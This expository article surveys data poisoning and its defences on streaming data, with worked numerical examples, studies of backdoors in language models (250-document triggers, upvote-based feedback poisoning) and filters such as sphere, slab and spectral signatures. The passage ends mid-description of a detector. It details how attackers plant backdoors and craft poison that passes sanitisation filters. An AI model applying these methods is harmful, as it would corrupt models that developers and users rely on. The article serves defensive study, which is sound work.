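# Defences against data poisoning and their costs on streaming data

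## How poisoned data changes a model, and what a data stream adds

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training data, or adds to it, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. A spam filter, for example, retrains on incoming mail, so a spammer can send messages solely to make the next version of the filter worse. Malware detectors have the same weakness, as do large language models, which learn from public web pages and users' ratings of their answers.

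Most defences were developed for a fixed dataset that someone can examine at leisure before training starts. Many working systems instead learn from a stream of data, which arrive in order and update the model as they arrive, usually in small groups called batches.

### How one sample moves a model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, which textbooks write together as θ. A simple spam filter might have one parameter per word, while a large language model has billions. To train a model is to adjust these numbers, and two quantities guide the adjustment. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model is on a given sample. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on that sample:

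θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · gradient

Here t counts the updates, and the learning rate η is a small positive number that scales each step. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies the simplest form of this rule, which makes one update per arriving sample. With batches, the learner averages the gradients over each batch and takes one step. The rule does not account for where a sample came from or whether anyone vouches for it.

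A model with a single parameter is enough to see the consequences. Let θ track the typical value of some reading, let the loss on a reading x be ½(θ − x)², and let η be 0.1. The slope of that loss is θ − x, so the update is

θ ← θ − 0.1(θ − x)

and each sample pulls θ a tenth of the way towards itself. Suppose honest readings sit at 0 and so does θ. One poisoned reading of x = 10 moves θ to 1. A second moves it to 1.9, since the remaining gap is now only 9. After ten in a row θ stands at 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5. Honest zeros pull it back at the same rate, and it takes eighteen of them to get θ below 1 again.

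The attacker has no reason to stop at 10. A single reading of 100 would take θ to 10 in one step, which is why gradient clipping limits the size of each step. Batches also help a little. If the ten poisoned readings of 10 arrive in one batch with ninety clean readings of 0, the average gradient at θ = 0 is −1 and θ moves by only 0.1.

### What attackers want and what they can alter

Researchers sort poisoning by its aim. An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, as in the example just given. A targeted attack causes errors only on chosen inputs, such as letting one sender's spam through. A backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, such as a sticker in a photograph or an odd phrase in a text. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski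 and colleagues, 2025) classes backdoors as a special kind of targeted attack. Keeping the two separate is more useful here, because an attacker can trigger a backdoor at will on any input that can carry the pattern.

The one-number model can't hold a backdoor, because any change to θ applies to everyone. A deep network can hold one because, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, it has enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples with little loss of performance on benign ones. A defender who watches only overall accuracy will probably notice an indiscriminate attack but miss a backdoor.

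The same survey groups attacks by what they change. Some change only the labels, for example by marking a spam message as legitimate. Some alter the inputs but keep the labels correct, which makes the poisoned samples hard for a human checker to spot. Others change both inputs and labels or invent new samples, and this group includes most backdoor attacks.

In federated learning, many devices keep their data to themselves, each computes an update on its own data, and a central server combines the updates into a shared model. An attacker who controls one of the devices can send the server any gradient instead of poisoning the data. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* that this also makes human monitoring harder, because a person can look at a suspicious photograph but learns little from a long list of numbers.

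### A fixed dataset and a stream

Suppose two learners receive the same hundred readings, ninety honest zeros and ten poisoned tens. The first has them all as a fixed dataset and finds the θ with the lowest average loss, which is the mean, 1. The second receives them as a stream and applies the update above, so its result depends on their order. If the poisoned readings come last, θ ends at 6.5. If they come first, the ninety zeros that follow bring θ down to about 0.0005.

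With a fixed dataset, an attacker has to insert the poison before training begins and usually can't control the order of training, because the learner shuffles the data and passes over it many times. Pang and colleagues stress that a stream lets outsiders control the order, because the model trains on samples as they arrive. An attacker who can see the model's current state can also tailor each new sample to it.

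Suppose a filter rejects any reading more than 3 away from the current θ. Poison prepared in advance at x = 3 passes the filter but can never move θ beyond 3. An attacker who can read θ can instead send θ + 3 every time. Each sample passes and moves θ by 0.3, so twenty of them bring it to 6. Once θ is past 3, the filter also starts rejecting the honest readings of 0.

Attackers differ in how much of the stream they know and where they can insert samples. Wang and colleagues distinguish a semi-online attacker, who knows the whole clean stream and may insert samples anywhere in it, from a fully-online attacker, who knows only what has arrived so far and can add samples only at fixed positions. They assume that both attackers know the defence in use. The fully-online attacker is the more realistic of the two.

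The defender, meanwhile, loses advantages that a fixed dataset provides. The learner usually sees each sample only once, so the defender has no second chance to spot a poisoned one and often no clean way to undo its effect on the model. The defender also has limited time to check each batch before the next arrives. Zhao and colleagues already call thorough inspection of every sample impractical for large fixed datasets. On streams, according to Pang and colleagues, services such as recommendation systems may monitor only accuracy or recall to save computation. Attackers can plan around such monitoring, for instance by spreading poison over many batches so that accuracy barely changes until one last batch makes it collapse.

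Pawlak and colleagues compared joint and sequential training on real images. They split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each, and corrupted one task with ordinary image distortions such as blur. When a network trained on all the tasks at once, the corruption did not hurt its accuracy on the other classes. When the tasks came one after another, the same corruption reduced accuracy on classes learned both before and after the corrupted task. The attacker in this set-up needs no access to the model and no knowledge of the other tasks. The learners they tested store no old samples, so a system that keeps and replays some of its past data may lose less accuracy. They also point out that most standard filters assume only a small fraction of the data is bad, whereas an attacker can poison one small task in a sequence almost completely.

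A data stream can also undergo concept drift, a genuine change over time in the data a model receives. If the true reading rises from 0 to 10, the ten genuine samples that follow produce exactly the same updates as the ten poisoned ones did, so a defence that blocks the poisoned updates also blocks the correct ones. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) prove a limit of this kind for learners that penalise each update for moving too far from the previous parameters, when an attacker poisons a constant proportion of all tasks with a consistent shift. For some problems, no such learner can guarantee that its error settles down, because the malicious shifts are statistically indistinguishable from legitimate ones. This is a worst-case result about one family of methods, and Hu and Duan also find kinds of attack with provable defences, but it means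 that no choice of penalty can always distinguish poisoning from drift.

### How much poison a language model needs

People have been attacking systems that learn in public for years. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes how Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours online because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. The estimate of how much poisoned data an attacker needs, however, has changed recently.

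Earlier work on language models assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would be a large amount of text when the data run to hundreds of billions of words. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of normal text, followed by a fixed phrase (the backdoor pattern) and then random gibberish. They aimed to produce a model that writes normally until the phrase appears and then produces nonsense.

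The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250. The share of training text those 250 documents made up fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about as well. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Raising the clean data for an 8-billion-parameter model from 1,000 samples to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

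To explain why the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share, Souly and colleagues guess that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. In side experiments, poison packed densely into a few batches had less effect per document than poison spread thinly over many. The one-number model behaves similarly: ten poisoned readings shift it by 0.1 inside one large batch and by 6.5 as ten separate updates. Souly and colleagues leave the idea for further work, but if it holds, training on a stream of many small batches would help an attacker.

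The result is limited, partly because producing gibberish on command is about the simplest backdoor there is. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a second backdoor, which switched the language of the output, and the team did not test whether any of the backdoors survives the full safety training of a commercial model. In its summary of the study, Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting documents into the training set.

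In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard it is to get poisoned text into training data through the comment sections of public web pages. They used archived pages to avoid poisoning real data. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the injected comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to clean training data. Together, these rates give an attacker roughly a 0.13% chance of success per attempted page, so placing 250 documents would require trying some 190,000 pages. This would be laborious by hand but easy with a script. Their tests of the effect on models were more reassuring. They planted a preference for one company over a rival, and after instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one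 with 709 million kept under 15%.

The near-constant count applies to backdoors. General damage depends instead on the poisoned share of the data, as the one-number model shows. If a share p of a fixed dataset sits at 10 and the rest at 0, the best θ is 10p, and its loss on honest data is ½(10p)², or 50p², so halving the share of poison cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that damage should generally follow such a square law when the training objective varies smoothly with the share of poison around a well-behaved optimum. In their own language models, the damage still grew as a power of the share, but the exponent was not a whole number and drifted with model size and training time. Either way, an attacker who wants to make a model worse across the board needs a substantial share of the data, while one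 who wants a backdoor may need only a few hundred documents. A defence that looks for a large bad fraction will catch the first attack but miss such a backdoor.

### Poisoning through user feedback

Web text reaches a model in occasional large training runs. User feedback is closer to a stream, since companies collect it continuously and retrain on it from time to time. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists user feedback among the ways to poison a model without access to a company's internal systems. Attackers coax the model into undesirable answers and then reward those answers with a "thumbs up".

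Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tried this on open models of 7 billion parameters. An ordinary user can only prompt the model and vote on its answers, so their attacker asks the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to state either that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle or that no such species exists. The attacker upvotes the false answer whenever it appears. The coin flip makes the false answer appear often enough to reward, but not every time. If it always appeared, the gradient could do little to raise its probability.

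When a tenth of the 2,000 feedback samples were poisoned, the model picked the false claim on 51% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. This rose to 65% when the attacker also appended the question "What is a Wag?" to the prompt. The model's general ability, measured on a short standard test, stayed about the same. The number of poisoned samples again mattered more than their share of the data. In an experiment with fake financial news, the model still gave the false answer 73% of the time with 100 poisoned samples among 10,000 clean ones, compared with 34% with no poisoned samples.

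Multiple-choice tests, however, overstate the attack's effect. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the fake news, the model reverted to what it had learned before the attack, even with 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000. It took 5,000 out of 10,000 to get false answers 16% of the time. But the standard 200 poisoned samples of insecure code were enough to make the model switch off a basic security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suspect that it is easier to reinforce something a model already sometimes does than to teach it a new fact. This seems right, and it is a concern for anyone who runs a coding assistant.

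They also repeated the multiple-choice attack with direct preference optimisation, a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They call the effect comparable, but their figures, 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers, look much weaker. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap under the same method. With a tenth of the pairs poisoned, its models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to new prompts. All of this feedback was simulated, and companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

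### Where a defence can act

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by whether they work before, during or after training. Post-training defences examine a finished model for signs of poison, usually using a small clean dataset. A model trained on a stream is never finished, and by the time such an examination ends, it has trained on several more batches.

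For a stream, it makes more sense to follow a single sample through the update rule. A defence can act before the learner uses the sample, by comparing it with trusted data and rejecting, for example, a reading of 10 when clean readings are at 0. It can act during training on the sample, by changing how the model learns so that a corrupted input does less harm. The main method of this kind is adversarial training, which distorts the training inputs on purpose. Or it can act on the resulting update, by limiting how far θ may move in one step, regardless of the sample.

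## Scoring each point against trusted data

A defender needs to know what honest samples look like to reject suspicious ones before the learner trains on them. The defender usually collects and checks a small set of trusted data before the stream starts, and summarises it in a few statistics. The defender then scores each new sample by how far it departs from these statistics and discards any sample whose score exceeds a limit. The reasoning is that poison that looks just like clean data should hardly change the model, so an effective attacker has to send something unusual.

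### Three distance rules

Take a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each sample has a list of features x and a label y. Averaging the trusted samples of each class gives two class centres, μ+ and μ−, and μy stands for the centre of the class that a sample's label assigns it to. Three simple filters then accept a sample only if it meets these conditions:

- Norm limit: ‖x‖ ≤ R, where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin.
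- Sphere defence: ‖x − μy‖ ≤ r, so the sample must lie close to its own class centre.
- Slab defence: |(μ+ − μ−)·(x − μy)| ≤ s.

The dot in the slab rule multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The score is therefore the sample's distance from its centre, measured along the line joining the two centres, multiplied by the distance between the centres. Moving the sample at right angles to that line does not change the score.

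Suppose the positive and negative centres are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the sphere limit is 4 and the slab limit is 8. A positive-labelled sample at (2, 9) fails the sphere test because it is 9 away from its centre, but passes the slab test with a score of |4 × 0 + 0 × 9| = 0. A positive-labelled sample at (−1, 0) passes the sphere test because it is only 3 away from its centre, but fails the slab test with a score of |4 × (−3)| = 12. It looks like a mislabelled negative sample, since it is only 1 away from the negative centre. A norm limit would never catch it, because it is closer to the origin than either centre is.

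A defender can apply the sphere and the slab together or either one alone. Tighter limits constrain an attacker more but raise the false-positive rate, the share of clean samples that the filter rejects.

### Scores on learned features

Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing, so defenders often pass each sample through a network and score its learned features, written z here. Three scores are common.

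Kernel density measures how crowded the neighbourhood of z is. The defender stores the features z₁, …, z_N of N trusted samples from the class in question and computes

KD(z) = (1/N) Σ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / σ²)

where σ sets how quickly a stored sample stops counting as near. With σ = 1, a stored sample at distance 1 contributes 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3 contributes about 0.0001. A low total marks an outlier.

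Local intrinsic dimensionality uses only the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_K from z to its K nearest stored neighbours:

LID(z) = −[(1/K) Σ log(rᵢ / r_K)]⁻¹

The formula estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from z. A point inside a cluster has some neighbours very close and others further off. Distances of 1, 2 and 4, for instance, give a score of about 1.4. A point off to one side of the data has all its neighbours at roughly the same distance, and distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give a score of about 7.1. A high score is therefore suspicious.

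The third score fits a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution to the trusted features of each class and asks how likely z is under it. Leaving out a constant, the log-likelihood is

−½ (z − μy)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μy) − ½ log det Σ

Here μy is the class centre in learned features and Σ is now the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Points with equal scores lie on a sphere stretched to fit the data, so a departure from the centre matters less in a feature that varies more. If one feature has a standard deviation of 3 and another has a standard deviation of 1, a departure of 3 lowers the score by 0.5 in the first and 4.5 in the second.

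These scores differ widely in how much storage they require. With ten classes, 512 learned features and 1,000 trusted samples per class, kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality both require storing every sample's features, about 5 million numbers. A Gaussian score with one covariance matrix for all classes requires ten centres and a 512-by-512 matrix, about 270,000 numbers. Giving each class its own matrix raises that to 2.6 million. On a stream, every update changes the network that computes the features, so the stored values go out of date and must be recomputed. Accumulative poisoning spreads small changes over many batches, so it should also be harder to detect by scoring individual samples.

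### How much damage fits inside the permitted region

A filter cannot remove all poison, because a careful attacker keeps poisoned points within the region it permits. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) showed how to calculate an upper limit on the remaining damage for a learner that filters a fixed dataset and then trains on the rest.

Suppose there are n clean samples and the attacker adds εn poisoned ones, all inside the permitted region. For any parameters θ, define

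U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × loss of θ on the worst permitted point

The learner chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together. That total, divided by n, can't exceed U(θ) for any θ, because no poisoned sample can have a higher loss than the worst permitted point. Losses are never negative, so the learner's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed U(θ) either. Every θ gives a valid cap on that loss, and the defender searches for the θ with the lowest cap.

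In the one-number model, let honest readings sit at 0, let the filter permit readings from −3 to 3, and let ε be 0.1. At θ = 0 the clean loss is zero and the worst permitted reading has a loss of ½ × 3², or 4.5, so the cap is 0.45. The attacker can do much less harm than that. Putting all the poison at 3 moves the best θ to 0.27, where the loss on honest readings is only 0.04. The cap is loose here because most of it is loss on poison that the model doesn't fit. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the cap is much tighter when the model fits the poisoned points well.

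The search alternates between finding the worst permitted point for the current model parameters θ and adjusting θ to reduce the loss. The points it collects form an actual attack, so the defender gets both an upper limit on the loss an attacker can cause and an example of how close an attack can come to that limit. The method assumes that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data, and that removing legitimate outliers does not change the model much. It also requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which rules out neural networks.

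They tested it on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary, using a combined sphere and slab filter with the true class centres. On two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even when the attacker added poisoned samples equal to 30% of the clean data. The guaranteed upper limits on error were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB film reviews, adding 3% poisoned samples raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 features, one per word, and most words have little to do with whether a review is favourable. These words widen the region the filter permits without moving the two class centres further apart.

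A defender never knows the true centres, and the filter is much weaker when it uses centres computed from the incoming data. With 30% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, and on the dogs and fish from 1% to 22%. They put most of the poison at a single location, which shifted a class centre sideways and rotated the slab until the poison passed the filter. At 5% poison or less, they could still certify both image tasks. Trusted reference data prevents this attack, but only while it still matches the stream.

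In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to pass five filters: the sphere, the slab, and three that drop, respectively, samples with high loss, samples far from their nearest neighbours, and samples outside the few directions in which the data mostly vary. Each filter removed the most anomalous 5% of each class, and the attacker could add up to 3% poison. The attacks raised the error of a spam classifier trained on emails from the energy company Enron from 3% to 24%, and the error on the film reviews from 12% to 29%.

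The attacker also bunches the poisoned samples together. A nearest-neighbour filter flags isolated points, and ten poisoned samples at one location all have close neighbours. Koh and colleagues prove that bunching doesn't weaken the attack on support vector machines and logistic regression if the permitted region for each class has no dents or holes. Copies of just two distinct points, one per class, can then produce any model that a more varied set of poison could. A defender could delete duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

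Bunching does not get poison past the sphere and the slab, because a few percent of poison barely moves a class centre. The attacker instead searches for the most harmful points within these filters' limits. The faster version of this attack first picks "decoy" parameters, a bad model that still fits the clean training data fairly well, and then finds permitted points that will lead the learner to those parameters. This also defeats the loss filter, since the poison has a low loss under the model it produces. The attack reached 17% error on the Enron data in 27 seconds on two processor cores, while an older style of attack that adjusts the poison step by step took 286 minutes.

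Trusted data would have done little to help the sphere and the slab. In these tests both computed their centres from mixed clean and poisoned data, but an attack that took their limits from the clean data alone still worked almost as well. Trusted data would help more against bunching, which places poison in the data that the other three filters learn from. Bunching would not fool a nearest-neighbour filter that compared each sample only with trusted ones. The sphere was still useful because without a limit on how far away poison can lie, an attacker could change the model arbitrarily. The slab reduced the damage by a few more percentage points, while the nearest-neighbour filter and the one based on the data's main directions added almost nothing. Results again varied by dataset. The step-by-step attack raised the error on the dogs and fish from 1% to 8% but barely affected the digits.

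*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes the general weakness of these filters to the assumption that poison lies far from clean data in the space where the filter measures distance. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, go further and reject the sphere and slab filters as not viable, citing their failure on film reviews. That seems too harsh, given how well the same filters did on the digits. Whether they work depends on the data, and a defender can estimate the risk in advance by running the attacks on a clean sample.

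Müller and colleagues prefer a method called Trim, which needs no trusted data. It fits a model, keeps the samples with the smallest errors, refits on those and repeats. However, the defender has to guess the poisoned share. In their tests with 4% poison, Trim left some of it in when the guess was too low and threw away useful data when it was too high. Their improved version searches for a good guess automatically. Both versions refit the model repeatedly on a complete dataset, which a learner on a stream doesn't have.

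### The same filters on a stream

Wang and colleagues tested the norm limit, sphere and slab defences on a learner that updates on one sample at a time. Their two attackers differ in both what they know and what they aim to do. The semi-online attacker knows the whole clean stream and tries only to bring the final θ close to a chosen target model θ*. The fully-online attacker tries to maximise the model's mistakes on clean samples throughout the stream.

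The theory covers logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. With labels of +1 and −1, its update is

θ ← θ + η · y·x / (1 + exp(y θ·x))

The fraction multiplies yx by a positive number, so each sample pushes the weights in the direction of yx. An attacker who wants to move the weights from θ to θ* therefore sends a positive sample that points from θ towards θ*. A norm limit can't prevent this, because it restricts a sample's length but not its direction.

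Wang and colleagues prove that each such sample cuts the remaining distance to θ* by at least a fixed fraction. To get within ε of a target of length λ, the attacker needs a number of samples proportional to log(λ/ε). If each sample removes a tenth of the remaining distance, 22 samples reduce it to about a tenth of its starting value, and every further 22 divide it by ten again. A smaller limit R makes each step shorter, so the attack needs more samples, but it also excludes honest data, and if R is smaller than every honest sample, the learner trains only on poisoned samples.

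The attacker does not need extreme values either, as one of the paper's examples with a single weight shows. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the target is 1 and the learning rate is 1. One positive sample at x = 1.63 moves the model exactly to the target. An attacker who can send only x = 10 needs at least eight samples, and one who can send only x = 20 needs at least 551. The model already classifies such large samples with great confidence, so they produce almost no gradient. With the squared loss in the one-number model, by contrast, a reading of 100 did ten times as much damage as a reading of 10.

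The sphere and slab can stop the attack completely if they exclude every sample that pushes the model in the direction the attacker needs. In the earlier example, with centres at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), suppose training on clean data gives the first feature a positive weight and the attacker wants to make it negative. A slab limit of 8 permits positive samples with a first coordinate between 0 and 4, and negative samples with one between −4 and 0. In both cases the first coordinate of yx is zero or more, so no permitted sample can lower the weight, however many the attacker sends. A limit of 9 also permits a positive sample at (−0.25, 0). This lowers the weight only slightly, but the attacker can repeat it, and the number of samples needed again grows with the logarithm of the precision.

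The sphere limit of 4 in the same example is already too loose, since it admits the positive sample at (−1, 0). To block this attack, the limit could be no more than 2, which is the distance from each centre to the origin. That may be acceptable with two features. With 100 features, each varying around its class centre with a standard deviation of 1, an honest sample typically lies about 10 away from its centre, so a sphere of radius 2 would reject almost every honest sample. A slab limit of 8 would still keep about 95% of them, because the slab score measures variation in only one direction. This probably explains much of why the slab did better in the experiments.

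The experiments used four tasks: breast cancer diagnosis with 9 features, film reviews compressed to 100 features, handwritten 1s and 7s, and pictures of bags and sandals. In the semi-online tests, the attacker added between 80 and 200 samples at the end of the stream and aimed for the exact reverse of the clean model. The norm limit was the weakest defence. The slab defence resisted the attack over the widest range of limits, including some that kept 70% to 80% of the clean samples. Wang and colleagues also adapted the bunched attack of Koh and colleagues for a stream, and found it ineffective because it ignores the order in which samples arrive.

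In the fully-online tests, the attacker supplied a tenth of the samples. The slab was again the most effective filter on all four tasks. The sphere beat the norm limit on every task except film reviews. On that task, an attacker facing a weak filter could cause more errors than the number of poisoned samples sent. The lowest error mostly came from limits that kept 70% or 90% of the clean data. Tighter limits slowed learning too much, and looser ones let the poison work faster.

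An attack's success also depends on how easily clean data can repair the model. Wang and colleagues prove that when the data has a single feature, which always reveals the class, an attacker who adds one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean samples, even if the only defence is a norm limit. They contrast this with a task that has 10,000 features, where each clean sample carries information about only one of them. In that task, the same share of poison can, with a probability above 99%, cause errors on at least half of the first million clean samples.

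These results look much better for the slab than those of Koh and colleagues, but the tests differed. The filters that Koh and colleagues broke removed only 5% of the data, while the slab that held up on a stream could remove 20% to 30% of the honest samples. The film reviews had 89,527 features in Koh and colleagues' test and 100 in the streaming test. The semi-online attacker was also trying to reverse the model, which requires a push along the line between the class centres, the direction in which the slab is strict. In the two-feature example, an attacker could still send positive samples at (2, 9) and build up a large weight on the second feature, which would add errors if that feature is mostly noise. Adding a sphere makes each push smaller but does not prevent it. A defender can expect a strict slab to stop the crudest reversal of a simple model, but to give less protection where many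 features are irrelevant.

The theory doesn't extend to neural networks, and Wang and colleagues leave backdoors, targeted attacks and correctly labelled poison to future work. They also assume that the defender initialises the filter by computing the centres from clean data that an attacker can't tamper with. The first version of their abstract mentions powerful attacks for cases where an attacker can tamper with this data.

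Concept drift can make even clean starting data outdated. As honest samples move away from the original centres, a fixed filter rejects more and more of them, until the model stops learning at the time when updates matter most. The defender can update the centres from samples that pass, but an attacker can then gradually shift the centres by sending samples just inside the limit, as in the earlier example where each poisoned reading was 3 above the current θ.

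In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019) propose two defences based on the learner. One analyses each data point's impact on the classifier, which measures harm more directly than distance does. The other adaptively combines classifiers with different learning rates. They report that their experiments support the usefulness of both against online attacks.

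In the one-number model, ten poisoned readings of 10 move a learner with a rate of 0.1 from 0 to 6.5, but move one with a rate of 0.01 only to 0.96. Mixing learning rates could therefore help, because a combination that gives more weight to the slow learner during an attack would have much less error. But if the true reading has moved to 10, the fast learner needs 22 honest samples to reach 9 and the slow one needs 230, so the combination still has to distinguish poison from drift.

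## Finding poisoned groups in a network's learned features

Trusted data go out of date as a stream drifts, and some defenders have none. Without trusted data, defenders can still search a collected dataset for a group of samples that doesn't belong. Backdoor samples usually share a pattern, so a network that has learned the backdoor should give them similar features. Bunching poisoned samples together helped Koh and colleagues get them past a nearest-neighbour filter, but here it should make them easier to find.

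### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed one of the first defences against backdoors. Their attacker adds a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, to images of one class, labels them as another class (the target class) and mixes them into the training data. The defender then takes these steps:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poison included.
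2. Take all the samples with a given label and record their learned features z from one of the network's later layers.
3. Subtract the average of these features from each sample's features.
4. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
5. Give each sample the score ((z − average)·v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
6. Remove the highest-scoring samples, repeat for every other label, and train a new network from scratch on what remains.

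The number removed from each class is one and a half times the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects.

Suppose a class has 1,000 samples and two learned features. The 950 clean samples scatter around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, and the 50 poisoned ones scatter around (0, 10) with the same spread. The average is then (0, 0.5). The first feature has a variance of 1. The gap between the groups raises the variance of the second to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10², or 5.75, so v, the direction of greatest variance, points along the second feature. Each sample's score is its squared distance from the average along v. A typical poisoned sample scores 9.5², or about 90, while only one or two clean samples score above 12. A defender who expects 50 poisoned samples removes the 75 with the highest scores, which include all 50 poisoned ones.

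The same procedure fails on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between images hide a small mark. The mark is easier to detect in the learned features because a classifier amplifies whatever helps it predict the label, and the mark predicts the target label almost perfectly. When Tran and colleagues compared 5,000 clean images with 500 poisoned ones, the two groups separated clearly by position along v but overlapped heavily on a simpler statistic, the length of their feature vectors.

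They tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 in the target class. Before removal, the network gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of test images that carried the mark. After removal and retraining, that share fell to within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 92% to 93%. More than half of the runs left no poisoned images. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, too few to restore the backdoor. The method also worked when the team merged cats and dogs into a more varied class of "pets".

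The method cannot show that a dataset is clean, because the defender fixes the number of removals in advance. Someone who expects up to 250 poisoned images removes 375 from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of these 3,750 images are clean, which is about 7% of the clean data. If there was no attack, all 3,750 are clean.

### How far apart the groups must be

Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, Δ the distance between the average features of its clean and poisoned samples, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that v separates the two groups if ε is below one half and

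Δ² ≥ 6σ² / ε

"Separates" here means that, for some cut-off along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples fall short of it.

The ε in the denominator comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that in any one direction, at most a fraction ε of a group can lie more than σ/√ε from the group's average. Two groups whose averages are 2σ/√ε apart along v therefore overlap very little, and squaring that distance gives 4σ²/ε. The condition has a 6 instead of a 4 because v may not point straight from one group to the other.

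The guarantee requires the groups to be 7.7 standard deviations apart with 10% poison, 11 with 5%, and 39 with 0.4%. The example above, with 5% poison, just misses this requirement. The method still works on it, but the guarantee also has to cover distributions with far more extreme samples than a bell curve has.

An attacker can therefore escape the guarantee by using fewer poisoned samples or by making their learned features more like those of clean data. Variation in the clean data can also hide the poisoned samples. Suppose the first feature in the example has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. Its variance is then 9, which exceeds the second feature's 5.75, so v points along the first feature, where poisoned and clean samples look alike. Removing 75 samples would then catch about four of the 50 poisoned ones, roughly as many as random removal would.

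### Clustering and whitening

Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, does not require the defender to guess how much of the data is poisoned. According to *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), it takes features from the network's last hidden layer, sorts them into clusters and discards the anomalous clusters. In the simplest version, the defender splits each class into two clusters and suspects the much smaller one, so the clustering determines how many samples are removed.

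Lin and colleagues attribute the method's failures partly to clustering algorithms' tendency to produce clusters of similar size. The common algorithm k-means, for example, looks for the split that most reduces the total squared distance between samples and the centres of their clusters. In the original example, with a standard deviation of 1 in both features, splitting off the 50 poisoned samples reduces this total by 4,750, while cutting the whole class in half along the first feature reduces it by only about 640, so k-means separates the poison. With five poisoned samples in the same place, splitting them off reduces the total by only about 500, so k-means cuts the clean samples in half instead and misses the poison.

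SPECTRE (Hayase and colleagues, 2021) addresses the case where clean variation hides the poison. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an improvement on spectral signatures that adds whitening and a robust covariance estimate. Whitening rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction. If the clean variances are 9 and 1, dividing the first feature by 3 makes the second, with its variance of 5.75, stand out again.

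However, the defender has only the mixed data, in which the variances are 9 and 5.75. Whitening with those numbers would bring both features to a variance of 1 and erase the difference. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which should stay close to 9 and 1 because a small share of extreme samples can't move it far. SPECTRE can still depend on good guesses of the target class and the number of poisoned samples. Yang and colleagues supplied both when they tested it, but a real defender wouldn't know them.

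### Detection rates in a recent comparison

Lin and colleagues compared twelve existing detectors with their own, called RPP, for randomised probability perturbation. RPP examines samples one at a time. The defender first trains a preliminary network on the suspect data, then adds random noise to each sample several times and measures how much the network's output changes:

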